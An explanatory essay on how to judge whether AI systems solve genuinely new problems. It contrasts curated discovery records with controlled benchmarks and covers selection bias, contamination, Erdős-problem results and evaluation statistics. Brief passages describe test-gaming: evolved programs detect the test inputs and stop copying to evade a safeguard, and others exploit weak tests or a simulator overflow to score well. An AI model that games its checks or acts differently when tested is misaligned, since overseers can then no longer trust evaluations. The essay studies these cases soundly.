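# Stories of AI ingenuity and controlled puzzle benchmarks as measures of novel problem solving

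## Two ways to test whether AI can solve new problems

Novel problem solving by an artificial intelligence (AI) system means reaching a solution that the system could not have retrieved, or lightly adapted, from its training data. This definition is hard to apply because current systems learn from a very large amount of published text, which may already contain the answer to a difficult question. Two kinds of evidence help show whether AI can do more than recall. A discovery record is a collection of cases in which an AI system found something new or surprising, and its compiler chooses them after seeing the results. A controlled benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that every system attempts under stated conditions, and the testers count every failure.

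People read such evidence as a sign of how soon AI could do research unaided. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading AI companies increasingly use AI systems in their research, and that some observers take this as evidence that fully automated AI research is on the way. Forecasters revise their dates as results come in. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, one forecaster moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028 for AI that a company would rather keep than its entire staff of software engineers. The group revised its dates again in November. The evidence also matters for safety, because a system that can find an unexpected proof might also find an unexpected way around a safeguard. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes an early case involving small programs that copied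 themselves, mutated and competed. The researcher Charles Ofria tried to stop them from evolving faster copying by testing each mutant in isolation and deleting any that copied faster than its parent. Copying rates rose anyway, because some programs evolved to stop copying when given the test's fixed inputs.

### Models, agents and harnesses

Most of these systems are built on a language model, a program that predicts the next piece of a text from everything before it. Training adjusts the numbers inside the model until its predictions improve. A reasoning model is a language model that produces a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that these steps improve performance and give people something to inspect. The steps make a large difference on unfamiliar tasks. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026),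 language models without them still did poorly in March 2026 on the 2019 puzzle set where OpenAI's first reasoning models had made their breakthrough.

An agent is a model together with a harness, the software that gives it the task, stores its memory and provides tools such as a web search or a place to run code. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the harness scaffolding. The harness can determine whether a model solves a problem. In *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, Liu (2026) compares two attempts at a problem about algebraic groups. GPT-5.5 Pro, used through its ordinary web interface, produced a wrong proof, while GPT-5.5 in a harness called Rethlas produced a correct one in 44 minutes. Rethlas runs a loop in which one agent writes a proof and another checks it without having seen how the first arrived at it. Liu helped to develop Rethlas and chose the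 example, so it is weak evidence of how often a harness helps, but it shows why a claim about whether a model can solve a problem needs to specify the harness.

### New to the system, new to the world, surprising to the designers

In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden (2004) imagined a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* and who compares the healing power of sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. Shakespeare had the idea first, but the girl still had to think of it herself. Boden called an idea psychologically creative if it is new to the person who has it, and historically creative if nobody has had it before. Every historically creative idea is also psychologically creative, since an idea that is new to everyone is new to its author.

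The same distinction applies to machines. In February 2026 eleven mathematicians set a challenge called First Proof, consisting of ten questions from their own current research. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, they already had the answers but chose questions unlikely to have appeared in any model's training data. At least a couple of the problems had been open for years before the mathematicians solved them, according to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026). A model that solved one had probably done something new to itself, but its answer was not new to the person who set the question.

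In August 2026, three researchers assisted by Anthropic's model Claude announced a result new to the world, a Hadamard matrix of order 668. A Hadamard matrix is a square array of plus and minus ones in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Order 668 was the smallest size at which mathematicians expected one to exist but had not found it.

Lehman and colleagues define surprise as an outcome that differs significantly from what the experimenter expected, so whether a result is surprising depends on the experimenter. In their best-known example, from 1994, Karl Sims bred simulated creatures for speed over the ground. He hoped they would evolve limbs or snake-like motion. Instead, they evolved into tall, rigid towers that fell over, which gave them a high average speed for the ten-second trial. Although everyone already knew that tall things fall, the result was a surprise because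 Sims had not noticed that his measure of speed would reward falling.

A single result can be new in more than one of these senses. When mathematicians used Google DeepMind's system AlphaEvolve to study ways of reordering a list, its output led them to a structure of high-dimensional cubes that they had not asked for and that nobody had noticed before. But each sense requires different evidence. Showing that a result is new to the world requires a search of the literature, showing that it is new to the system requires knowledge of the training data, and showing that it surprised the designers requires a record of what they expected.

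A solution can be new to the world and still be only a light adaptation of something the system has already seen. If a computer multiplies two forty-digit numbers that nobody has multiplied before, the product is new to the machine and to the world, but the method is centuries old. *Can LLM Agents Discover?* (2026) applies to AI research agents Boden's point that anything new to the world is also new to whoever produces it, and *Creative Priming* (2026) adds that the gap between the two kinds of newness is shrinking as models absorb more of what people know. Neither point addresses light adaptation. The relevant measure is the distance between the solution and what the system had already seen, which is a matter of degree. Boden's own scale helps somewhat, because it separates unfamiliar combinations of familiar ideas, exploration of an established way of thinking, and changes to the way of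 thinking itself, which make previously unthinkable ideas possible.

### A proof of an open conjecture

In July 2026 OpenAI announced a proof of the cycle double cover conjecture, a well-known problem about graphs, which are sets of points joined by lines called edges. A cycle is a closed loop of edges that visits no point twice, and a bridge is an edge whose removal would split the graph into more pieces. The conjecture states that every graph without a bridge has a list of cycles that together use each edge exactly twice. In a cube, the six square faces form such a list, because every edge borders two of them. The same method works for any bridgeless graph that can be drawn on paper without edges crossing, but many graphs can't be drawn that way. Most press reports called the problem 50 years old, but *Some Early Results by Tutte Regarding the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture* (Zhang, 2026)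 cites a 1987 letter from the mathematician Bill Tutte showing that it is at least 80 years old.

OpenAI's *A Proof of the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture* presents a three-page proof and attributes it entirely to the model GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra.

1. By a standard argument, it is enough to treat graphs in which three edges meet at every point.
2. A theorem from the 1970s makes it possible to label each edge with a string of three bits, never 000, so that the three labels at every point add up to 000. Addition works bit by bit, with 1 + 1 = 0.
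3. The new step replaces each label with a pair of strings that differ by that label. If the labels at a point are *x*, *y* and *z*, the pairs {*t*, *t*+*x*}, {*t*+*x*, *t*+*z*} and {*t*, *t*+*z*} meet this condition for any string *t*, and every string that appears at the point appears on exactly two of the three edges. Now pick one string and keep only the edges whose pair contains it. Those edges form closed loops. Each edge has two strings in its pair, so the loops for all eight strings together cover it twice.
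4. One difficulty remains, which is that the two ends of an edge may call for different pairs. Choosing a *t* at every point so that the ends agree means solving a system of linear equations in bits. Such a system has a solution unless some combination of the equations cancels all the unknowns and leaves 0 = 1. The proof shows that whenever the unknowns cancel, the number left over counts certain edges twice, once from each end. It is therefore even, and in this arithmetic even means zero.

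Mathematicians could check this proof quickly. *A proof of the cycle double cover conjecture by OpenAI* (Oum, 2026) rewrites the argument with slight changes, in a form meant for teaching advanced undergraduates. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a formal verification, in which a computer checked every step of a proof written in Lean, a strict logical language. The Lean proof took 5,713 lines and assumed only some results from earlier work. Formal verification shows that the statement, as encoded, follows from the assumptions, but it cannot show that the result is new.

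It is harder to say how much the proof adds to the work it builds on. According to *Scientific American*'s *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*, it needed surprisingly few new ideas and mostly combined methods that people had already tried. On Boden's scale, that makes it a combination, or an exploration of known territory. But graph theorists had known the labelling theorem for about fifty years without finding the rest of the proof, which is a reason to doubt that the adaptation was minor. However, the mathematician Andrew Sutherland suggested to *Scientific American* that experts and students may spend less time on a problem once it has a reputation for being hard, so an easy solution can go unnoticed.

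The proof took considerable compute. The prompt let the model split its work among up to 64 parallel agents and told it to spend at least eight hours before giving up. OpenAI's paper does not report how many other open problems the same model and prompt had failed to solve.

### A puzzle with a hidden rule

ARC-AGI, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence, is a benchmark of coloured-grid puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1 & ARC-AGI-2 Guide* includes a very small puzzle. In the version below, 0 is an empty cell, the other digits are colours, and a slash separates the top row from the bottom row.

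| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | 1 0 / 0 0 | 1 1 / 1 1 |
| Example 2 | 0 0 / 4 0 | 4 4 / 4 4 |
| Example 3 | 0 0 / 6 0 | 6 6 / 6 6 |
| Test | 0 0 / 0 8 | ? |

The single coloured cell fills the grid, so the answer is four 8s. None of the examples uses colour 8 or has a coloured cell at the bottom right, so copying an earlier output would fail. The solver has to work out that the output takes the cell's colour, whatever the cell's position. Real tasks have grids of up to 30 by 30 cells and much less obvious rules, but they need no specialist knowledge. One wrong cell makes the whole answer wrong.

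Every task in the set counts towards the score, including the ones a system fails. The organisers counted human attempts the same way. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that human volunteers made 13,405 attempts on candidate puzzles for the second version of the benchmark, of which 8,277 succeeded. Calculating a success rate requires the total number of attempts, including failures.

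A benchmark score is good evidence of novel problem solving only if the test is kept out of the training data. Contamination is the presence in that data of test tasks, their answers or close relatives. ARC-AGI keeps some of its tasks private to prevent it, but this has not been enough to keep the puzzles unfamiliar. When the ARC Prize Foundation tested Google's Gemini 3, it sent the grids as bare digits, without naming the benchmark or saying which digit stood for which colour. In its reasoning, the model still called 3 green and 6 magenta, which matches the benchmark's colour code. The foundation concluded that ARC-AGI data was well represented in the model. The result shows that the format was familiar to Gemini 3, but not that the model had seen the private tasks, since a thousand training puzzles are public and anyone may train on them. Even so, a model that has practised on enough similar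 puzzles has less to work out during the test.

Discovery records have the same problem in the form of rediscoveries, which are solutions presented as new that had already been published. In January 2026, a model produced a proof of a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, number 397 on a public list. The proof seemed to be another success on an open question until people found that the same problem had been set in a Chinese team selection test in 2012.

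The puzzle's main weakness is that nobody needs the answer. Its author knew the rule in advance, a solution exists, and most people find it within minutes. Research is different, according to Liu, because a problem may have no solution, or none that existing methods can reach, a proof can take months, and an early mistake can waste all the work built on it. The cycle double cover conjecture had all of these difficulties until July 2026, so success on it is direct evidence about research, which a solved puzzle is not. But the public heard about this attempt because it worked. When OpenAI published solutions to ten more open problems on 1 August 2026, it put the cost of each at under $2,000, a price at which a large company could afford many failed attempts. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) remarked that there was no news of how many other problems had cost the same and produced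 nothing.

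## What a success proves when failures are not counted

One verified success proves that an AI system can solve a problem. It is weak evidence for any particular success rate, because a system that succeeds half the time and one that succeeds once in ten thousand attempts can both produce it. Estimating the rate requires knowing the total number of attempts, including failures.

In January 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro helped to solve problem 281 on the Erdős list. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*, the mathematician Terence Tao called this perhaps the most unambiguous case of an AI solving an open mathematical problem. Tao also put the success rate of AI tools on the Erdős problems at only one or two percent. These statements are compatible, because AI tools can solve an open problem and still fail on most of the others.

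Even an existence claim depends on how good the checking is. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) works this out for tests that try to make a model produce harmful output. If a test wrongly reports success for an incapable model with probability ε, a reported success multiplies the odds that the model is capable by 1/ε, which is 50 for an error rate of 2%. Hidden attempts also weaken this evidence. If a system produces 1,000 wrong proofs and each has a 0.2% chance of getting past human checkers, the chance that at least one gets through is about 86%. Formal verification largely removes this risk, but it can't reveal undisclosed human help.

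### How reporting filters the evidence

In a post on the social network Mathstodon on 17 January, Tao (2026) explained that people and companies have little incentive to report that an AI tool made no progress on an open problem, and that reported failures are less likely to spread than successes. He based his estimate of a one or two percent success rate on a database in which Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven record both outcomes. With more than 600 problems still open, even that rate would yield about six to twelve solutions. Tao considered the number of AI contributions impressive, but noted that they were overwhelmingly at the easy end of the list and that the median problem was still out of reach.

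AI systems have since solved some famous Erdős problems, including the unit distance conjecture, but most announcements still leave out the failures. In April, Tao described the results to Quanta Magazine as "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures." In his August essay, *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao (2026) adds that developers often don't disclose how many attempts they made, how much human help and computing power they used, or how close the problem was to earlier literature. Without the number of attempts, announced solutions are "a numerator without a denominator" (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026, *FrontierMath Erdős*), so readers can't calculate a success rate from them.

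Tao's argument describes a selection bias, a distortion that arises because successes are more likely than failures to reach the public. A short formula gives its size. Let *p* be the true success rate, *r*₁ the probability that people report a success, and *r*₀ the probability that they report a failure. Then

share of successes among reports = *p r*₁ / (*p r*₁ + (1 − *p*) *r*₀)

At a success rate of 1.5%, the middle of Tao's January estimate, 10,000 attempts would produce 150 successes and 9,850 failures. If, for illustration, people reported 90% of successes and 1% of failures, there would be 135 reported successes and 98 or 99 reported failures. About 58% of the reports would be successes, and a reader who took that as the success rate would overestimate it almost fortyfold.

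A reader could correct for this by running the formula backwards, but only if they knew how much more likely people are to report a success than a failure. In the example, they are 90 times as likely. If they were only 9 times as likely, the same 58% would imply a true success rate of about 13%, and if they were 900 times as likely, it would imply about 0.15%. If nobody reports failures, every report is a success whatever the true rate, so the share of successes can't be used to estimate that rate.

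Researchers have measured this kind of filter in other fields. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) cites Scheel and colleagues' comparison of two kinds of psychology paper. A positive result appeared in 96% of 152 ordinary papers but only 44% of 71 Registered Reports, which journals agree to publish whatever the outcome. If 44% were the true rate for both groups, and publication the only difference between them, the formula would imply that a positive result was about 30 times as likely to be published as a negative one. Neither assumption is safe, because researchers may choose Registered Reports for riskier ideas, and those writing ordinary papers can keep reanalysing their data until they find a positive result. But the gap is so large that it is hard to believe the published rate of positive results is close to the true rate.

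The same work cites a review by McGreivy and Hakim of 82 articles that applied machine learning to equations of fluid flow. Of these articles, 93% claimed to beat traditional numerical methods, but 79% of those claims rested on comparisons with a weak version of the traditional method. Many of the published successes were therefore doubtful, which added to the problem of missing failures.

### How far one success should shift an estimate

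A likelihood ratio measures how strongly an observation favours one hypothesis over another. It is the probability of the observation under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second. Suppose a strong system solves 1% of the open problems it attempts and a weak one solves 0.1%. If a developer announces a single attempt beforehand and it succeeds, the result favours the hypothesis that the system is strong by 10 to 1.

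Now suppose that the developer made 1,000 attempts and announced only that the system had solved a problem. The strong system was almost certain to succeed at least once. The weak one had about a 37% chance of failing every time (0.999 to the power of 1,000), and so a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The strong system was therefore only about 1.6 times as likely as the weak one to produce the announced success. The table shows how the strength of this evidence changes with the number of attempts, and how it would change if the developer disclosed all of them.

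| Attempts | Strong system's chance of at least one success | Weak system's chance of at least one success | Ratio, strong to weak, after news of at least one success | Ratio, strong to weak, after full disclosure of exactly one success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% | 10 to 1 | 10 to 1 |
| 10 | 9.6% | 1.0% | 9.6 to 1 | 9.2 to 1 |
| 100 | 63% | 9.5% | 6.7 to 1 | 4.1 to 1 |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% | 1.6 to 1 | 1 to 840 |

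If the system made 1,000 attempts, disclosing that number reverses the conclusion, even though the press release could be identical in both cases. A system with a 1% success rate should have solved about ten problems, so a single success is very strong evidence that the system is the weak one.

Longer lists of successes have the same weakness. Ten solved problems might come from 1,000 attempts by the strong system or 10,000 by the weak one. Cost puts some limit on the number of attempts. At $2,000 each, the upper limit for OpenAI's August solutions, 10,000 attempts would cost $20 million, far more than an amateur with a subscription could spend.

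What counts as an attempt also matters. Kaur argues that an expert who sends a model a hundred prompts, each adapted to the last reply, has run one trial, because the prompts aren't independent. By the same reasoning, the 64 parallel agents allowed for the cycle double cover proof together made one attempt if they shared their work. Independent runs on the same problem would each count as an attempt, as would runs on other problems.

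Anthropic's published evaluation of Claude 2 shows how the choice of unit changes a rate. The company reported that 4 of 328 test prompts, about 1.2%, had produced a response more harmful than a fixed refusal. But it had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all. Kaur points out that readers cannot tell from the report how many of those were harmful, so they cannot calculate the rate per response, which is what a user who receives one response needs.

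### Naming the target beforehand

Success on a target named in advance is better evidence than success on a target chosen afterwards. Suppose a developer tries a system once on each of 600 open problems. A weak system has a 0.1% chance of solving any particular problem and a strong one has a 1% chance, but even the weak system has a 45% chance of solving at least one. If the developer names a problem first, the strong system is 10 times as likely as the weak one to solve it. If the developer waits to see which problem is solved and then announces that one, the strong system is only about 2.2 times as likely to produce a success, even though the problem and the proof may be exactly the same.

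Naming a target in advance is not enough if many other groups name targets too. If 600 research groups each publicly name a different problem and make one attempt, and newspapers cover only a group that succeeds, a newspaper reader is back at 2.2 to 1, even though every group honestly predicted its target. The Bonferroni correction, a standard statistical adjustment for this problem, in effect multiplies the probability of a chance result by the number of tests. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* applies it to tests of several capabilities at once. With 600 targets, a 0.1% chance of success on each becomes a chance of up to 60% that at least one group succeeds, so a success is no longer surprising.

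Some statisticians dispute that it matters whether a researcher chooses which quantity to study before or after seeing the data. Senn (2008) discusses Dawid's 1994 argument about Bayesian statistics, in which a researcher starts with a probability for each hypothesis and updates it on the data. Dawid argued that once the researcher has used all the data, the conclusion about the quantity is the same either way. Frequentists, who judge a method by how often it would mislead over many repetitions, generally hold that the selection does matter.

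The disagreement has limited effect here because Dawid's argument assumes that the researcher has all the data. A Bayesian who knew the outcomes of all 1,000 attempts in the table would use the last column and could ignore which success the developer chose to publicise, but someone who had read only the announcement would have to allow for the attempts from which that success was selected, and would get the much weaker ratio in the second-to-last column.

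The practical remedy is a fixed list of problems, chosen and published before any system attempts them, with a report on every one. Adamczewski and Bloom did this for 68 open Erdős problems. They reported their extra attempts with larger budgets separately so that these would not inflate the score.

### What a benchmark score supports

A controlled benchmark measures successes out of a number of tasks fixed in advance. If a system solves 80 of 100 hidden tasks, the best estimate of its success rate is 80%. The standard error, which measures how much the score would vary between random samples of tasks, is the square root of 0.8 × 0.2 / 100, or 4 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors each way, so here it runs from about 72% to 88%. Halving the width of the interval would take four times as many tasks. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends publishing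 the standard error beside every score.

This calculation treats the 100 tasks as independent random draws from a much larger pool. But tasks often come in families, such as puzzles built on the same rule, and a system that fails one member of a family is more likely to fail the rest. Kaur uses a standard correction that divides the number of tasks by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the size of a family and *ρ* is the correlation within it. With families of ten and a correlation of 0.1, the 100 tasks give about as much information as 53 independent ones, and the margin grows from 8 points to about 11.

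Evaluators also choose what the score is meant to measure. *New Report*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in February 2026, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, or performance on the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, or performance on the wider universe of similar questions. Generalized accuracy is more uncertain because the questions in the test may happen to be easy or hard. Some pairs of language models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

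NIST's data also show that the same average score can result from different patterns of failure. The models it tested scored roughly 83% both on questions about simple tables and on questions about whether an argument is logically valid. On the table questions, a model's results varied less between attempts at the same question and more from one question to another, so a second attempt at a failed question is more likely to succeed on the logic set. Similarly, a 1% success rate on open problems might mean that a system can reliably solve one problem in a hundred, or that it has a 1% chance on each and would solve many of them with enough attempts.

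None of these margins covers tasks from a different source. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of a system that answers 60% of the cybersecurity questions in a standardised set. The system should do about as well on other questions from that set, but real attacks don't come from a standardised set. The difference between a test and ordinary use can be large. Kaur compared two benchmarks of harmful requests with 9,089 messages that real users had sent to chatbots. On one measure of similarity in wording, the benchmark prompts scored 0.18 with one another and 0.057 with the real messages. Most real messages are harmless, so this comparison doesn't show how closely the benchmarks resemble real attacks.

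Mathematical work on testing supports the same caution. Wu, Sima and Szpankowski's *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* identifies conditions under which random tests can certify performance across several environments. It also proves impossibility results for capabilities that amount to following a rule in every case, including the worst. A score of 80% on hidden grid puzzles is thus good evidence of how a system will do on more puzzles by the same designers. Using that score to predict success on open problems in graph theory requires separate evidence that systems that do well on the puzzles also do well on the open problems.

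### When every attempt fails

The true rate can be above zero even when the score is zero. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended a rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication. If an event has not occurred in *n* cases, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/*n*, provided that *n* is above 30. This rule of three comes from setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ, the chance that an event with probability *p* never occurs in *n* cases, equal to 0.05 and solving for *p*.

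Four of the five models that Adamczewski and Bloom tested solved none of the 68 problems. By the rule of three, the upper limit on each one's true success rate is about 4.4%. The fifth model, GPT-6 Astra, solved two, or 2.9%, which is below that limit. A model with a true rate of 2.9% would score zero on 68 problems about 13% of the time, so a single zero doesn't show that a model is weaker than GPT-6 Astra. Four zeros are harder to explain by chance. The limit applies only to problems like these, which Bloom picked for their interest and apparent difficulty.

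A more serious limitation is that the rule applies only to the model and harness tested. In one cybersecurity benchmark that Barnett and Thiergart describe, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the buffer overflow flaws, which are bugs that let a program write beyond its allotted memory. With a new harness from Project Naptime, the same model exploited 71% on its first attempt and all of them when it had several attempts. More trials with the old harness would have narrowed the confidence interval around 5% without showing that the model could do better with a different one. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that a success sets a lower bound on what a system can do, while failures can't set an upper bound.

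Showing that a capability is rare also takes many trials. Ruling out a success rate of one in a thousand at the usual 95% confidence takes about 3,000 trials without a success. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi found that several widely cited evaluations reporting that a model lacked a dangerous capability had too little statistical power for the thresholds their policy claims implied.

### When one success is enough

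Tao's complaint does not apply to every question about risk, because some can be answered without a success rate. Barnett and Thiergart argue that security measures must at least guard against what a system has already done, and one verified case is enough to show what it has done. For example, once some of Ofria's digital organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves during the test, the test was no longer a reliable safeguard, however many other mutants it had caught.

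A low success rate also does little to stop someone who can afford many attempts and can easily tell when one has worked. A system that succeeds once in a thousand attempts on average has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts and a 95% chance in 3,000. An attacker looking for one software flaw may be in this position, as may a mathematician with a formal proof checker and a large budget. The success rate matters much more if each failure is expensive or alerts a defender.

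Other decisions depend on the rate from the start. Anyone forecasting when AI will take over research has to consider how often it succeeds and at what cost, and a company deciding whether to release a model to millions of people needs to know how often it will cause harm. A single bad result can even be mild evidence that harm is infrequent. In Kaur's calculations for a test of 520 prompts, one harmful output favours a harm rate of 0.5% over a rate of 1% by about 7 to 1, because the higher rate would be expected to produce about five.

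## How collections of AI ingenuity are compiled

The value of a collection of AI discoveries as evidence depends on who chose the cases, who checked them and what was left out. Methods vary widely. One group asked colleagues for their best stories, a programmer judged the output of his own program, an AI company published results from its own model, and three researchers had a language model read every mathematics paper posted to the preprint server arXiv over nearly six months.

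### Stories from digital evolution

Digital evolution searches for designs by imitating natural selection. A computer copies programs or virtual creatures with small random changes, scores each copy and breeds from the best. The scoring rule, or fitness function, stands in for what the researcher wants. People in the field had long swapped stories about strange results but rarely published them. Lehman and colleagues explain that a strange result often meant the experiment had failed to answer its question, and that surprise is too subjective to fit easily into a scientific paper.

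Retelling bias distorts stories that spread by word of mouth, as people repeat them without mentioning qualifications, human help or earlier sources. To limit this bias, the organisers sought accounts from the people who had run the experiments. They sent a call for anecdotes to the field's mailing lists, received 90 submissions and published 32 anecdotes from the work of more than 50 researchers. Everyone behind a selected submission became a co-author of the paper.

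One anecdote concerns GenProg, a program that repairs faulty code by evolving changes to it. Its fitness function is the number of tests that the changed code passes. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs tried it on a program that sometimes failed to sort a list of numbers. Their tests checked only whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which passed the tests because it contained no numbers out of order. The tests would have worked well enough for a human programmer, who knows without being told that a sorting program has to return the numbers it received.

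Another comes from Robert Feldt, who in 1997 tried to evolve control software for the gear that stops aircraft as they land on a carrier. The aircraft's hook catches a cable, and the software varies the pressure on two drums attached to the cable so that the aircraft stops quickly but smoothly. Feldt expected this to take many generations, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. He could find no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so he suspected the simulator, which turned out to be at fault. When a force was too large for the computer to store, the number rolled over to zero. The fitness function rewarded low forces because they put little stress on the aircraft and the pilot, so some solutions got a perfect score by applying an enormous force that the simulator recorded as zero.

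Both stories come from people close to the work, which is the collection's main strength. Lehman and colleagues call it fact-checked, but some of the events were more than twenty years old by 2018, and a first-hand account still depends on the contributor's memory and records. Selection bias is a bigger problem. The organisers describe the collection as "greatest hits", and the 90 submissions can't serve as a denominator for how often surprises occur, because they were all surprises somebody thought worth sending in. The number of digital evolution runs that produced nothing surprising is missing.

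For this reason the collection supports some of its conclusions better than others. Lehman and colleagues write that the variety of anecdotes shows how common and widespread such surprises are. The anecdotes come from many laboratories and from tasks as different as lens design and video games, so they do show that surprises are widespread, but they can't show how common surprises are.

### The discoveries credited to AM

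Selection is harder to see when the person who built a system also runs it and reports what it found. In 1976 Douglas Lenat completed a doctoral thesis on AM, a program that explored elementary mathematics. AM started with concepts about sets and about 240 heuristics, or rules of thumb, many of them modelled on how mathematicians work. It kept a list of tasks, such as finding examples of a concept or applying an operation to a special case, and always took the highest-priority task. The concepts were short programs written in Lisp.

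Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, reconstructed AM's best-known series of discoveries, which led from lists to a famous conjecture about prime numbers.

1. Lenat supplied a definition of when two lists are equal. AM loosened it into a test of whether two lists have the same size.
2. A heuristic called CANONIZE then looked for a standard form that would make any two lists of the same size equal. It replaced every element with the symbol T, so that any list of three things became T, T, T. Lenat named these lists "Numbers".
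3. AM carried over operations on lists to the new objects, which gave it addition and multiplication.
4. It noticed that the factors of some numbers, but not most, form a pair, as 1 and 7 do for the number 7. It made a new concept of the numbers with this property, which are the primes.
5. It restricted addition to primes and noticed that the sums covered the even numbers. This is Goldbach's conjecture, which states that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.

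Unlike many later compilers, Lenat counted the failures. *Evaluating AM* (1978), the chapter in which he judged his program AM, reports about 200 new concepts. He considered about 130 acceptable, meaning that a mathematician might have thought them worth exploring, and about two dozen of those (about 12% of the total) significant. He called the remaining sixty or seventy "real losers". One of them tested whether two things were equal and then added the answer, true or false, to an unrelated set.

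Most of the significant concepts were already well known to mathematicians. Lenat singled out two ideas as new and unexpected. One was a study of numbers with more divisors than any smaller number, such as 12, which has six. This was partly a rediscovery, as he later learned that Srinivasa Ramanujan had defined the same numbers in 1915 and found the same regularity in their prime factors. The other was a small geometric application of Goldbach's conjecture, that any angle up to 180 degrees is within one degree of the sum of two angles that each measure a prime number of degrees.

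*Evaluating AM* also sets a demanding standard for newness, under which an idea should be unknown to both the program's author and its user. An author who already knows a result might unconsciously write heuristics that lead to it. A similar worry now applies to training data. Lenat reported that the discoveries came from runs without human guidance, but added that the best examples were fully developed only when a human took them over and worked on them by hand.

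Ritchie and Hanna (1984), in *AM*, objected that much AI research consisted of building large, impressive-looking programs without stating clearly what theory they embodied. They chose Lenat's program AM as their example because its performance was impressive and its techniques were obscure. Some of the published heuristics relied on terms that Lenat had never defined. One, for example, applied when two expressions were "structurally similar". Readers therefore couldn't tell how much of the discovery came from the heuristics in Lenat's thesis and how much came from code that the thesis did not describe.

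Lenat accepted much of this. He agreed with the critics' general point about how researchers should report their work, admitted some sloppiness, and explained that he had sometimes presented one large piece of code as several separate rules. But he maintained that the control structure was as simple as he had described. Lenat and Brown replied more fully in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, published in the same issue of the journal as the critique. They traced AM's success partly to its language, Lisp. Short Lisp programs happen to correspond to many mathematical ideas, so any system that generated enough of them would produce some that an observer could read as sophisticated concepts. They found this interesting in itself, and it led them to ask where the meaning of the discovered concepts "really resides".

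Given this concession, a fair reading of Lenat's 12% needs a second figure, the share of randomly generated Lisp programs that the same judge would have called significant. If that share was close to 12%, the heuristics were contributing little. The judge may also have added to the results. Haase points out that CANONIZE had produced only lists of Ts, and that Lenat connected them with numbers when he named them. On this view, a human reader completed one of AM's most important discoveries, even in a run that nobody had guided.

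In a 1991 abstract published by the University of Edinburgh, Ritchie noted that little research had built on AM's apparent breakthrough. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich called AM a success for its novel behaviour but a methodological failure, because nobody had done follow-up studies to find out why it succeeded and failed.

### A company's selection of its own results

AI companies now publish collections far larger than Lenat's, and they too choose from their own systems' output. OpenAI announced a broad range of new mathematical results from an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (6 October 2026), and consulted an independent advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton about how to publish them. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI maths release*, quoted the advisers' description of the release as "The beginning, not the completion" and reported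 that it contained 722 papers.

Counting papers makes the collection look larger than it is. Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) report in *From Solvers to Research* that the catalogue groups the papers into 372 families, each of which may contain a main result, supporting arguments, consequences and alternative proofs. On 7 October the company withdrew three papers because they all relied on a construction with a sign error, so one mistake removed three successes from any count based on papers.

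*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) summarises the company's disclosures. The company said it had fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and solved special cases of another 27%. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42%. By 10 October, four days after the release, the company had repaired 14 proofs in addition to the three it withdrew. Leech and colleagues consider this normal for research mathematics. The company published its prompts for only ten of the proofs, with condensed summaries of how the model had worked on them.

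A Lean proof may also cover only part of a family. For example, one family concerns Mahler's conjecture, which relates the volume of a convex shape to that of a partner shape called its polar. Jiang and colleagues note that the formal proofs for this family include selected geometric bounds but not its inequalities about functions. It would therefore be misleading to call the whole family formally verified.

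Unusually, the company also disclosed that it had posed roughly 4,000 problems to the model. Leech and colleagues divide 372 by this number and treat the result, about 9%, as the model's success rate. Jiang and colleagues object that the figures don't give a success rate, because the company selected and combined outputs to make the catalogue. This is a good objection. The true rate could be higher if the company left out some correct solutions or if one family answers several of the problems. It would be lower, about 6%, if only full solutions counted, since they make up 63% of the 372, or about 234.

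Even so, the disclosure is much more informative than a bare list of successes. If most of the full solutions hold up and each answers a different problem, the model solved at least several percent of the problems the company gave it, so these weren't a few lucky hits among millions of attempts. But that rate applies only to the 4,000 problems the company picked, and outsiders can't check whether it holds for others because the model remains internal.

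### The wiki on Erdős problems

Mathematicians outside the companies have also kept records. The best known grew out of a list by Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester. According to Quanta Magazine, he began gathering Erdős's problems in early 2023 because he found it hard to track which ones had been solved, and he put a couple of hundred on a website. Tao later started a wiki page to record what AI tools had contributed to the problems, and volunteers helped maintain it.

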